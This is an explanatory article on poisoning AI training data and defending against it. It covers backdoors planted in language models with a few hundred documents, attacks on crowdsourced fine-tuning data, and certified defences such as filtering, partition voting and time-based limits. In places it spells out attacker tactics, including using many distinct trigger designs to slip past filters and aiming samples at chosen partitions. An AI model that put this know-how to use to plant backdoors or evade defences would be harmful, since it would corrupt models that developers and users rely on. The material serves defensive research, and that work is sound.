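# Defending against data poisoning when the attacker can add more data than filters can stop

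## What data poisoning is and how an attacker can overrun a filter

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data an AI system learns from. A training procedure runs through many examples, the training data, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs fit the examples. Anyone who can change the examples can therefore change the model without touching its code or the computers it runs on. Large language models, which produce text by predicting it one fragment at a time, learn in two main stages, and attackers can target both. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, the developer then uses a far smaller set of chosen examples, often questions with good answers, to turn the pretrained model into an assistant.

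A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker has inserted or altered to change what the model learns. Some attackers try to make the model worse overall, so that a spam classifier, for example, lets through more spam and blocks more legitimate mail. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, liken this to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website until it stops working for everyone. Others use targeted attacks, which change the model's behaviour only on a few chosen inputs or for a chosen group of people.

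Much of the recent work on poisoning language models concerns a targeted attack called a backdoor, in which the model learns a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example from image recognition. The attacker pastes a small red square into some of the training photographs and labels them all "dog". The trained model still recognises a horse as a horse, but if someone adds a red square to the picture, it answers "dog". Ordinary testing usually misses the backdoor, because the model behaves correctly without the trigger and testers have no reason to include it.

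### How outsiders add data

Computer security traditionally keeps strangers out of a system. Steinhardt and colleagues pointed out that this works poorly for machine learning, because the most important ingredient, the training data, comes from outside. If a company trains on what its users write, an attacker needs only a user account to add poisoned data.

An attacker doesn't even need an account to poison pretraining data. Developers gather text from public websites, and anyone can put harmful material in a web page or blog post, as Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks of the Alan Turing Institute note in a comment quoted in Expert Insights' *It's Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought*. Attackers can also reach fine-tuning data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) distinguishes two ways of collecting it. In direct submission, contributors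 hand in finished pairs of questions and answers. In hosted interaction, a company keeps the conversations people have with its chatbot. The attacker then controls only the questions, because the company's own model writes the replies. Both methods have precedents. The developers of Vicuna, an open chatbot, used conversations people had shared through a site named ShareGPT, and the WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M collections consist of logged chats with the public.

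A third way to poison a model is through shared datasets, because many developers train on data that others collected. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) estimates that it would cost about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million captioned images. That is roughly 40,000 samples at less than a fifth of a cent each. The price would presumably rise once an attacker had used up the cheapest opportunities.

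The open web and open sign-up pages set no fixed limit on how much data an attacker can add. A person with one account can open another, and the owner of a website can publish a thousand more pages, much as the operators of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites, have done. Developers also keep collecting new data. In the formal model of Steinhardt and colleagues, the attacker can add examples but cannot modify existing ones, because reviews, comments and insurance claims arrive all the time, whereas changing old records would require a break-in. Money, labour and the risk of discovery do limit an attacker, and some of the defences in later sections try to make those limits more effective. But the defender does not set the limits and usually does not know what they are.

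### How many poisoned samples a backdoor needs

Researchers used to describe a poisoning attack by the percentage of the training data that the attacker controlled. Developers of large models could find this measure reassuring, because each generation of models trains on more text, so an attacker who needs a fixed percentage has to produce more poisoned text each time. For example, poisoning 0.1% of a corpus of 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) would take 260 million tokens.

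In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents could poison a model regardless of the size of its training set. They believed this was the largest pretraining poisoning experiment to date, and it was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal, after an earlier study of how best to use a given amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random places and ran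 every combination with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To measure success, the researchers had each model continue a set of texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase passed 200 by the end of training at every model size. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data. The results were similar for the 600-million-parameter model, where the share was over twenty times larger, at 0.0035%.

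Smaller experiments by the same team had similar results. The team resumed training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had already seen. Each poisoned sample was less effective when a batch (the group of examples used for one update of the parameters) contained many of them, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. The team also used fine-tuning to give Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

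The figure of 250 comes from the gibberish backdoor and may not hold for other attacks. In its account of the work, Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex goal, such as making an AI agent take malicious actions in one specific setting, would need more samples. They tested no models larger than 13 billion parameters, and they trained only the two smallest on more than the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data.

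A more serious gap is whether backdoors survive the training for helpfulness and safety that follows pretraining. In the same study's additional tests, they did not. Earlier results are mixed. One group found that gibberish backdoors survived while backdoors for harmful compliance mostly did not. Another found that larger models retained backdoors better, but it had inserted them at a later stage than pretraining. The experiments therefore do not establish how many documents it would take to leave a lasting backdoor in a finished assistant. They do show that a low percentage of poisoned data is not reassuring, because at the sizes tested, adding clean data did not raise the number of poisoned documents the attacker needed.

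Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 and 500 poisoned images of 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label "7". When the patch was put on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled them "7" only 9.8% of the time. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of 0 to 4 to the training set, the rate rose to 60.5%. This is probably because the patch always appears with the digits 0 to 4 in the poisoned images, so the model could associate the label "7" with either the patch or the digits. The clean images link those digits to their correct labels, which leaves the patch as the better predictor of "7".

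The same thing happened with a language model. A set of 5,000 poisoned examples, meant to make the model answer in German whenever the prompt contained a certain name, had no effect on its own. When the set was mixed with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German 72% of the time. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there was. A defender who trains a test model on a suspicious contribution alone may therefore find nothing, even though the poison will work once it is mixed with everyone else's data.

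Attacks on overall quality follow a different rule, and diluting the poison with clean data does protect against them. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained matched pairs of language models, one on clean text and one with a known share ε of corrupted tokens, and measured how much worse the poisoned model predicted clean text. The damage grew approximately as C·ε^a, where C and the exponent a changed with model size and during training. If the problem were smooth, a would be 2, because poison would shift the parameters in proportion to ε, and the loss on clean text grows with the square of that shift near its minimum. Ten times as much clean data would then cut the damage from the same amount of poison about a hundredfold.

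The fitted exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that this comes from data in which rare examples carry much of the useful signal. They solved a simplified model of such data exactly, in which a parameter q sets how quickly extreme examples become rarer. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of samples, the exponent is q/(q+2); if data is plentiful relative to parameters, it is 2 − 2/q. For q = 3, a tenfold dilution reduces the damage by a factor of about 4 in the first case and about 22 in the second. Dilution therefore helps, but by an uncertain amount. An attacker who wants to spoil a model for everybody has to add more poison as the training set grows, while one who wants a simple backdoor may not have to.

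### The arithmetic of overrunning a filter

The obvious defence is a filter, which is any procedure that tries to identify poisoned samples and remove them before training. Some filters search for odd strings, some measure how far a sample lies from its neighbours, and others use another language model to judge each sample. Like every defence, a filter works only if the attacker is limited in some way. The attack budget is the quantity that a defence assumes to be limited, which may be a number of samples, months or sources. The tolerance of a defence is the largest attack budget against which it still works.

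For a filter the tolerance follows from a short calculation. Suppose that an attack needs K poisoned samples in the final training set and that the filter catches a share r of those it screens. Of N submitted samples, N × (1 − r) get through on average. The attacker therefore has to submit

N = K / (1 − r).

The table applies this to the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study, which average 1,680 tokens each. It compares the total number of poisoned tokens with the 260 billion tokens used to train the study's largest model.

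| Share caught (r) | Documents to submit | Tokens | Relative to 260 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% |
| 90% | 2,500 | 4.2 million | 0.0016% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 42 million | 0.016% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 420 million | 0.16% |

Each additional nine in the filter's accuracy multiplies the attacker's work by ten. A filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents makes the tolerance a hundred times larger, which protects against an attacker with a small, fixed supply of documents. But the tolerance is finite for any filter that misses something, and a determined group could reach even the last row of the table. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. That is more than the 0.16% in the table, and it would come from a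 single website.

Chance changes the figures only a little. If the filter misses each sample independently, an attacker who submits just under 14% more samples, so that 284 get past it on average instead of 250, has about a 98% chance of getting at least 250 through.

The assumption that the filter catches or misses each sample independently is much weaker. Poisoned samples for one backdoor resemble each other, if only because they share a trigger, so a filter that recognises one may recognise them all. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a filter has a 99% chance of recognising a whole family of similar samples and otherwise misses all of them. An attacker who submits 25,000 copies of one design still gets 250 through on average, but has a 99% chance of getting none through. Adding more copies does not improve the chance of getting past the filter, and it may hurt the attack, because 25,000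 near-identical documents are far easier to notice than 250.

The attacker then benefits from using many different designs. If each design has its own trigger, its own 250 documents and an independent 1% chance of escaping the filter, 69 designs (about 17,000 documents) give an even chance that at least one gets through, and about 300 designs (75,000 documents) give a 95% chance. These totals are of the same order as in the simple formula, but coming up with hundreds of truly different designs is harder than producing thousands of pages. How closely real filters match either extreme has to be measured, and a defender who relies on catching whole families of attacks is counting on the attacker not to think of enough different ones.

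A defender might also make the filter stricter, but it would then discard more clean data. A corpus of 260 billion tokens would contain about 155 million clean documents if they were as long as the poisoned ones. A filter that caught 99% of the poison and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean documents would discard about 1.5 million clean documents to remove fewer than 250 poisoned ones, or about one in 6,000 of the documents it discarded. A developer who can draw on the whole web can tolerate losing 1% of the clean data. Losing 20% or 30% to raise the share of poison caught from 99% to 99.9% would be harder to accept, particularly because some kinds of text would lose more than others. A filter that looks for unusual samples also removes unusual clean ones, such as text in small languages or on obscure subjects, and Khaddaj and colleagues note that many of the patterns a model needs to do well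 on new inputs appear in only a few training examples.

The formula also treats r as a fixed property of the filter, but r depends on what the attacker submits. An attacker who knows or can imitate the filter will test samples privately and submit only those that pass, which brings r close to zero and N close to K. Samples subtle enough to escape notice may also teach the model less, so K may rise as r falls. The gibberish documents in the 2025 experiment would probably be easy for a filter to spot, and 250 well-hidden documents might not have the same effect.

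### What filters catch in practice

Steinhardt and colleagues studied adaptive attackers in 2017, when the usual targets were simple classifiers. They argued that a defence which stops every known attack may still fail against the next one, so they tried to find the most damage any attack could do. They assumed the attacker knows both the clean data and the defender's procedure, because security should not depend on secrecy. The defender finds the centre of each class of examples, discards points too far from it and trains a linear classifier on the rest. An algorithm then repeatedly finds the point that would most harm the current classifier while still passing the filter, adds it to the attack and updates the classifier. This produces an actual attack and an approximate upper limit on the damage any other attack could do.

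The results depended heavily on the data. On two image tasks, telling a handwritten 1 from a 7 and telling dogs from fish, a filter that knew the true centres held the error to at most 4% against every attack tested, even with 30% poison added. On IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%. Such text has thousands of word features, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, which gives an attacker plenty of room to place poison inside the region that the filter accepts. The error rose this much even though the filter's thresholds were set at the 70th percentile of the clean data, strict enough to reject nearly a third of the honest examples.

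A real defender does not know the true centres and has to estimate them from data that already contains the poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues accounted for this, 30% poison shifted the estimates enough to raise the error on the handwritten digits to 40%, compared with at most 7% for the filter with the true centres. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for a modern language model, but any filter that learns what is normal from the data it screens has the same weakness, because the attacker can influence what it learns.

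Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data, the task of detecting poison has no well-defined answer. As one example, they pasted pictures of hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A model trained on the result was more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. The labels were still correct and a photo collection could plausibly include cats in hats, so it is hard to say why a filter should remove these images. Khaddaj and colleagues also found a trigger that nobody had planted. A model trained on the unaltered ImageNet will answer "tennis ball" if a tennis ball is added to a picture. A detector that flags patterns with a strong effect on the model's answers will flag this one too, and making an exception for it would also let through an attacker's trigger that imitates it.

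Every filter relies on some assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues review the common ones. Many filters assume that poisoned samples form a separate cluster in the model's internal representation of the data, but attackers who know this have built poison that does not. Others assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, which need not be true if the trigger is an object such as a hat. Others assume that training on poisoned samples does not improve accuracy on clean ones, which an attacker can get around by using correctly labeled samples. Methods that offer certificates, which are proofs that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction, assume that a model can perform well using only patterns common enough to outnumber the poison. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest pattern in the dataset, meaning that adding one more example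 containing it changes the model's output more than adding an example of any other pattern would. The advantage is that an attacker who evades this assumption has by definition planted a trigger weaker than a pattern already in the data. A defense based on this assumption worked against a range of standard attacks on images.

The argument rules out a filter that works against all poison by inspecting the samples alone. Filters can still catch crude poison, which does not break their assumptions, and a defender who knows something beyond the data itself, such as where a sample came from, is no longer in the position that Khaddaj and colleagues describe. Recent results with language models fit the argument. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports poison that survived all eleven data-level defences tested, although its success depended on its share of the training data,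 not the absolute number of samples.

Measurements now give r a value for ordinary crowdsourced data. Furukawa and Oprea studied an attacker who wants to steal other people's contributions. The poisoned examples make the fine-tuned model more likely to repeat its training questions, which the attacker then collects by querying the model. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of training questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose to 3.71 times the normal rate for one model on a mathematics dataset, and to 3.08 times for another on a mixed set of mathematics and code.

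To test whether screening would help, they hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones from the mathematics dataset and ran three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on the mixture. They scored each method by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall is r, the share of poisoned examples that the method flags. F1 is 1 for a perfect filter and falls towards 0 if either precision or recall does.

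The best result was an F1 of 0.378, with a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388, from a detector called CVDD that looked only at the answers. It missed about six in ten poisoned examples, and more than six in ten of the examples it flagged were clean. Five of the ten configurations tested caught nothing. The language-model judge had an F1 of 0.024, hardly better than the roughly 0.02 that flagging 2% of the examples at random would give. The detectors also had an advantage in this test, because the researchers knew that 2% of the examples were poisoned and set the detectors to flag that share, which a real defender would have to guess.

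This result comes from one dataset and one attack, whose samples look like ordinary questions and answers. The filter would presumably catch more of the poison if it contained garbled or offensive text. Still, with r at 0.388, an attacker needs only 82 submissions to get 50 examples through. Of the 100 in the test, about 61 would have remained. If those worked as well as the average poisoned example, they would have been enough to triple the leakage, since a smaller number had already done so.

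## Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data

A filter fails if the attacker adds enough poisoned samples that it doesn't recognise. Another family of defences keeps all the data but limits the influence of each sample. The defender splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate base model on each part and has the models vote on each prediction. Each poisoned sample can then corrupt only one base model, however well the attacker disguises it. The defender can also use the vote counts to calculate how many poisoned samples it would take to change a given prediction.

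### How Deep Partition Aggregation works

Most later work builds on the version that Levine and Feizi (2020) described in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. The defender chooses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each sample into a whole number. With k partitions, the remainder after dividing that number by k decides which partition the sample joins. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values. The hash must depend only on the sample itself. If it used a sample's position in the list, an attacker who inserted one sample at the front would shift all the others into new partitions and disturb every base model.

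The defender then trains one base model on each partition. Training has to be repeatable, so that an unchanged partition yields the same model. Neural network training normally starts from random parameters and uses the data in random order, so Levine and Feizi sorted the samples in each partition and fixed the random seed. For each input, every base model votes for a label, and the label with the most votes is the final prediction. Ties go to the label with the lowest index number.

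The certificate follows from counting. Inserting or removing one sample changes one partition, so it changes at most one base model and one vote. At worst that vote moves from the winning label to its closest rival, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has a votes and the rival b, the prediction survives any

ρ = (a − b) / 2

insertions and removals, rounded down. If the rival would win a tie, the defender subtracts one from the gap before halving it.

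Suppose 1,000 base models classify a picture, with 640 voting "stop sign", 200 voting "speed limit", and 160 voting for various other labels. With 220 changes, the attacker can bring the two leading labels to 420 votes each. Ties go to the label with the lower index. If that is "stop sign", the attacker needs a 221st change, so the certificate covers 220 changes. If it is "speed limit", the tie is enough and the certificate covers only 219. The scattered votes are less useful to the attacker, because moving one of them to "speed limit" narrows the gap by one instead of two. Altering a sample counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the new version may land in another partition. A certificate for 220 changes therefore covers 110 alterations.

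This argument holds regardless of what the poison looks like or how much the attacker knows. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) points out that the defender also doesn't need a clean copy of the data for comparison. If the data in hand differ from the clean data by no more than ρ samples, the vote gives the same answer as it would have on the clean data. That answer may still be wrong, because the certificate only protects against poison. The certificate also covers backdoors, since the defender counts the votes on the input as it arrives, including any trigger. The samples don't have to be independent. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to networks of linked items, provided that no item's partition depends on the value of another item.

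### The price in accuracy

Even a unanimous vote among k base models gives a certificate of only k/2, so a high tolerance requires many partitions. But each added partition leaves less data for every base model. Levine and Feizi measured the effect of this tradeoff on three standard image collections: MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (39,209 German traffic signs in 43 classes). For each, they reported the number of changes at which half the test images were still correctly classified and certified.

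On MNIST that number was 448 with 1,200 partitions and 509 with 3,000. Each base model in the larger ensemble was trained on about 20 digits and was right less than half the time, but the vote was right for 93.36% of test images. The method did worse on photographs. With 50 partitions on CIFAR-10, the vote was 70.16% accurate and the median certificate was nine changes, or about 0.02% of the training set. With 250 partitions the certificate fell to five, and with 1,000 the vote got fewer than half the images right without any attack. On GTSRB, 50 partitions gave a certificate of 20. Adding partitions increases the tolerance only as long as the base models can still learn the task from their smaller shares of the data.

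Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, got somewhat larger certificates by using each sample to train several base models. Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that every poisoned sample takes a vote from the winner, even though some base models already vote for the rival. Finite Aggregation cuts the data into k × d small partitions and gives each one to d of the k × d base models, following a fixed rule. Each base model still trains on 1/k of the data on average and each sample still reaches 1/k of the base models, but now the defender can check how those particular models voted.

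Suppose d is 4, and a sample reaches four base models, of which two voted for the winner, one for the rival and one for a third label. Poisoning the sample can narrow the gap by two votes for each model that voted for the winner, by one for the model that chose the third label, and by none for the model that already voted for the rival. The total is five votes, instead of the eight in the cruder calculation. To get the certificate, the defender adds up these totals across partitions, starting with the most damaging, and stops when the sum exceeds the gap.

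The table gives the largest improvement on each collection, with d set to 32. Each percentage is the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified.

| Collection | Changes allowed | Deep Partition Aggregation | Finite Aggregation | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 300 | 77.12% | 80.17% | 1,200 → 38,400 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 46.44% | 50.31% | 50 → 1,600 |
| GTSRB | 15 | 30.19% | 34.96% | 100 → 3,200 |

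Accuracy on clean data stayed about the same. Using 32 times as many models brought only a modest gain of three to five percentage points, which shrank to about half a point at 20 changes on CIFAR-10.

A related approach draws the subsets at random. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived certificates for several ways of drawing them. The defender can't train a model on every possible subset and has to estimate the vote from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a stated probability. This is a drawback for a public service, where small error rates add up over an unlimited number of queries.

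### Certificates since 2025

All of these certificates assume that a single sample can change a base model's vote, which is usually far too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculated how many training labels an attacker would have to change to switch each base model's vote to a given label. They then searched for the combination of switched votes that would change the ensemble's prediction with the fewest label changes.

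On CIFAR-10, the median certificate covered 219 changed labels with ten partitions and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it covered 356 with 12 partitions and only 82 with 1,200. A single model trained on all of CIFAR-10 still had some certified predictions at 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training set. In 2020, Levine and Feizi certified a higher median of 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 partitions and different base models. The newer results still cast doubt on the belief that strong certificates require very many partitions. Robust base models trained on plenty of data may do better.

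This does not directly apply to an attacker who keeps adding data. Mohgaonkar and colleagues consider only an attacker who can change labels but not images, and their exact calculation applies to idealised networks of infinite width. They still describe partition voting as the state of the art for general poisoning.

Another approach adds random noise during training so that no single sample can affect the model much. The technique comes from differential privacy, the mathematical study of how to learn from personal data without exposing individuals. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives certificates from such training, some for poisoning and others for combined changes to the training data and the test input. On CIFAR-10, its benchmark is still Deep Partition Aggregation with 100 partitions.

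### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Certificates on photographs have stayed small, possibly because of a limit that no voting scheme could overcome. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that the difficulty of a task limits how much poison any defence can tolerate. If the best possible learning method needs at least n clean samples to probably get a given test input right, the conjecture is that an attacker can reduce any learning method to guesswork on that input by changing on the order of N/n samples in a training set of N. If a task needs 1,000 clean samples and the training set has 50,000, the limit is on the order of 50. The conjecture leaves the constant open, so the actual limit could be several times larger or smaller.

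The intuition is that if someone needs n samples to grasp a task and an attacker poisons N/n of the N samples available, about one sample in every n will be poisoned. For a more careful argument, suppose the right answer to some question differs between two possible worlds, but only one sample in 1,000 would look different. A learner needs roughly 1,000 clean samples before it is likely to have seen any difference. For the same reason, an attacker needs to change only about one sample in 1,000 to make data from one world look like data from the other, and after that no method can tell which answer is right. Wang and colleagues proved both halves of this argument for any such pair of worlds.

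They proved the conjecture for three simplified tasks. In one, the inputs already fall into k perfectly separated groups, and the learner only has to match labels to groups. This takes on the order of k clean samples, and an attacker can prevent it by poisoning about 1/k of the data. In another, the learner has to memorise m inputs that have nothing in common, and the same results hold with m in place of k. In the third, each class is a round cloud of points with the same spread, and the task gets harder as the nearest clouds move closer together. For real photographs or text, the conjecture remains unproven, and n is unknown because nobody knows the best possible learning method.

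The conjecture also concerns a strong attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data, can remove samples as well as insert them, and targets a single input. It may overstate the danger of attacks on overall accuracy. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that different test inputs may require different poisoned samples, so one poisoned set might not be able to cause errors on all of them.

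If the conjecture holds, Deep Partition Aggregation is already close to the best that a defence can do. A defender whose base models need n samples each can form N/n partitions, and a clear majority among N/n voters gives a certificate on the order of N/n, which matches the limit up to a constant. Raising the tolerance then requires base models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tried this with data augmentation, which makes extra training images by altering existing ones. Their base models matched the old accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of it on GTSRB. This allowed them to use more partitions, and at a similar accuracy the vote tolerated roughly twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB. Augmentation may not explain all of the improvement, since they also trained the new base models for three to five times as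 many passes over the data.

Adding clean data also lets the vote tolerate more poisoned examples. If the partitions stay the same size, doubling the clean data doubles the number of voting models and roughly doubles the tolerance. In the backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues, adding clean data did not increase the tolerance of a single model trained on everything.

### What happens beyond the tolerance

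When the attacker exceeds the certified number, the guarantee no longer holds, but the prediction may still stay the same. The certificate assumes an ideal attacker, whose every sample changes the vote of a different base model. Ghitu and Wicker tested how far real attacks fall short of this. They divided a set of human preference judgements, used to make language models helpful and harmless, among 20 base models, so no certificate could cover more than about ten changes. They poisoned 10% of the set with an existing attack designed to insert a chosen name, such as "Tesla" or "Starbucks", into the model's answers. The attack succeeded in up to 48.9% of cases against a single model, but in no more than 5.73% against the ensemble for any combination of model, target and sampling temperature. However, the attack was not designed to beat voting, and an attacker who planned for the ensemble might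 do better.

A rough calculation suggests why voting can withstand more poisoning than its certificate guarantees. If each base model needed about 250 poisoned documents to learn a backdoor, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, an attacker would need about 55,000 documents, all in the right partitions, to turn 221 base models. If the documents were spread evenly over 1,000 partitions, the attacker would need about 250,000 for every base model to receive 250. This extrapolation is not a guarantee, because some attacks need far fewer samples per model and very small models may be easier to poison.

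An attacker who can insert unlimited samples can eventually reach every partition. If the hash function is public, the attacker can adjust each sample until it lands in a chosen partition, so 221 samples can reach 221 partitions. Keeping the function secret adds little protection, because 221 samples that fall at random into 1,000 partitions still reach about 198 different ones. Reaching all 1,000 takes about 7,500 samples on average.

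At that point the votes become misleading. If all 1,000 base models have learned the same backdoor, they vote unanimously for the attacker's answer and the formula gives a certificate of 500. This is correct in that the answer would survive another 500 changes, but the answer is guaranteed to match the one from clean data only if the attacker made no more than 500 changes in the first place. The defender cannot tell from the votes whether that is true, and has to establish it some other way or change what the budget counts, for example by training each base model on data from one period or one group of sources.

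### The cost for language models

Voting is much harder to use with a large language model than with an image classifier. In pretraining, each base model would get too little data. To certify a prediction against 250 poisoned documents, a developer needs about 500 base models even if they always agree. Split among 500 models, the largest training set in Souly and colleagues' experiments, 260 billion tokens, would give each one 520 million tokens. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, whereas the whole set supported one with 13 billion. Five hundred such models voting together would not write like the large one, because they would all lack the abilities that come with scale.

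Generating text also complicates the vote, because each token depends on those before it. A certificate for the tenth token holds only if the attacker can't change any of the first nine. The base models therefore have to agree on each token before any of them moves to the next, and the certificate for a passage is the smallest among its tokens. Ghitu and Wicker found that these guarantees weaken quickly as the number of poisoned samples grows. In the experiment with 20 base models and preference data, plain voting for OLMo-1B, one of the models tested, guaranteed an average of 6.14 unchanged tokens against one poisoned sample, but only half a token against nine.

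Ghitu and Wicker certify that an attacker cannot cause a specific harmful output, which usually takes more poison than causing just any change. They argue that preventing every change is the wrong goal, since a harmless answer can begin in many ways. In the traffic-sign example, suppose the label the attacker wants has only ten votes. Bringing it to a tie with "stop sign", at 325 votes each, takes 315 changes, compared with 220 for "speed limit". If a third label had more than 325 votes, the attacker would have to take votes from it as well.

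To test the method at scale on fine-tuning, they split 50,000 examples of an AI agent choosing which software tool to call into 500 partitions of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. The median certificate was 249 changes, about 0.5% of the examples and practically the maximum for 500 voting models. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 on a single graphics processor, because all 500 models had to run in turn. Running them in parallel would restore the original speed but require far more hardware. Adapting only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster, since the models can share the rest, but the median certificate fell to 163 and the accuracy to 54%.

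These certificates cover only the fine-tuning examples. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so if an attacker has planted a backdoor in that model, every copy may have it.

### Certifying a single training run

A defender who cannot train hundreds of models might prefer a proof about a single model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) tracks every set of parameters that an attacker could have caused an ordinary training run to reach. At each update, it calculates how far the permitted poison could push each parameter in either direction, and records a range instead of a single value. For example, if a clean update would move a parameter from 0.50 to 0.47 and poison could shift the result by 0.01 either way, the range becomes 0.46 to 0.48. The next update must allow for every starting point in that range as well as for more poison.

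At the end of training, the ranges contain every model that a permitted attack could have produced, along with many that no such attack could produce. If all the models in the ranges give an input the same label, that prediction is certified against the attack. The permitted attack can make limited changes to existing samples or add a limited number of samples with arbitrary content. Since the result is a single model, predictions take no more computation than usual, and the defender can train on all the data.

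The weakness is that the ranges widen with every update. Sosnin and colleagues keep them narrower with an optimisation method that needs more computation. But Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the bounds can become useless within a few training steps, especially when there are more than two classes, and that researchers have tried the method only on small, simple networks. Language models train for many thousands of steps. The approach may be more useful inside a vote than as a replacement for one. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used it this way to calculate how many changed labels each base model could withstand. In both uses, the limit on what the attacker can change is still defined as a number of samples.

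## Limiting an attack by its months instead of its samples

A limit on the number of poisoned samples is of little use when an attacker can easily produce more. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proposes limiting the attacker's time instead. Someone with a thousand accounts can do a year's worth of posting in one day, but all the posts will carry that day's date. A defence based on how many months an attack spans can therefore tolerate any number of poisoned samples, as long as they arrive within a limited period.

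### Earliness and duration

In this approach, each training sample has a timestamp that records when it became available for collection. A company can use the time a user created the data. Someone who scrapes the web can use upload dates from third-party sites, or the date they first found the sample.

Wang and Feizi describe an attack by two quantities. Its earliness is how long before the end of data collection it began:

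earliness = t_end − t_first + 1.

Its duration is the time from its first poisoned sample to its last:

duration = t_last − t_first + 1.

The added 1 makes both figures include the first and last periods. If a developer collects data until December and an attacker posts poison from March to May of the same year, the attack has an earliness of ten months and a duration of three. If the attacker is still posting when collection ends, earliness and duration are equal.

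The main assumption is that attackers cannot set timestamps directly, so an attack that starts in March cannot affect anything dated February or earlier. Attackers can still influence dates by choosing when to post, or by blocking someone's upload in April and resubmitting it in May. But both dates fall within the attack, and the definitions count removed samples as well as inserted ones. Wang and Feizi set no limit on how many samples the attacker inserts or removes. The guarantee is calculated for the worst case in every month the attacker was active, so a million poisoned samples in March weaken it no more than one does.

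### Temporal aggregation

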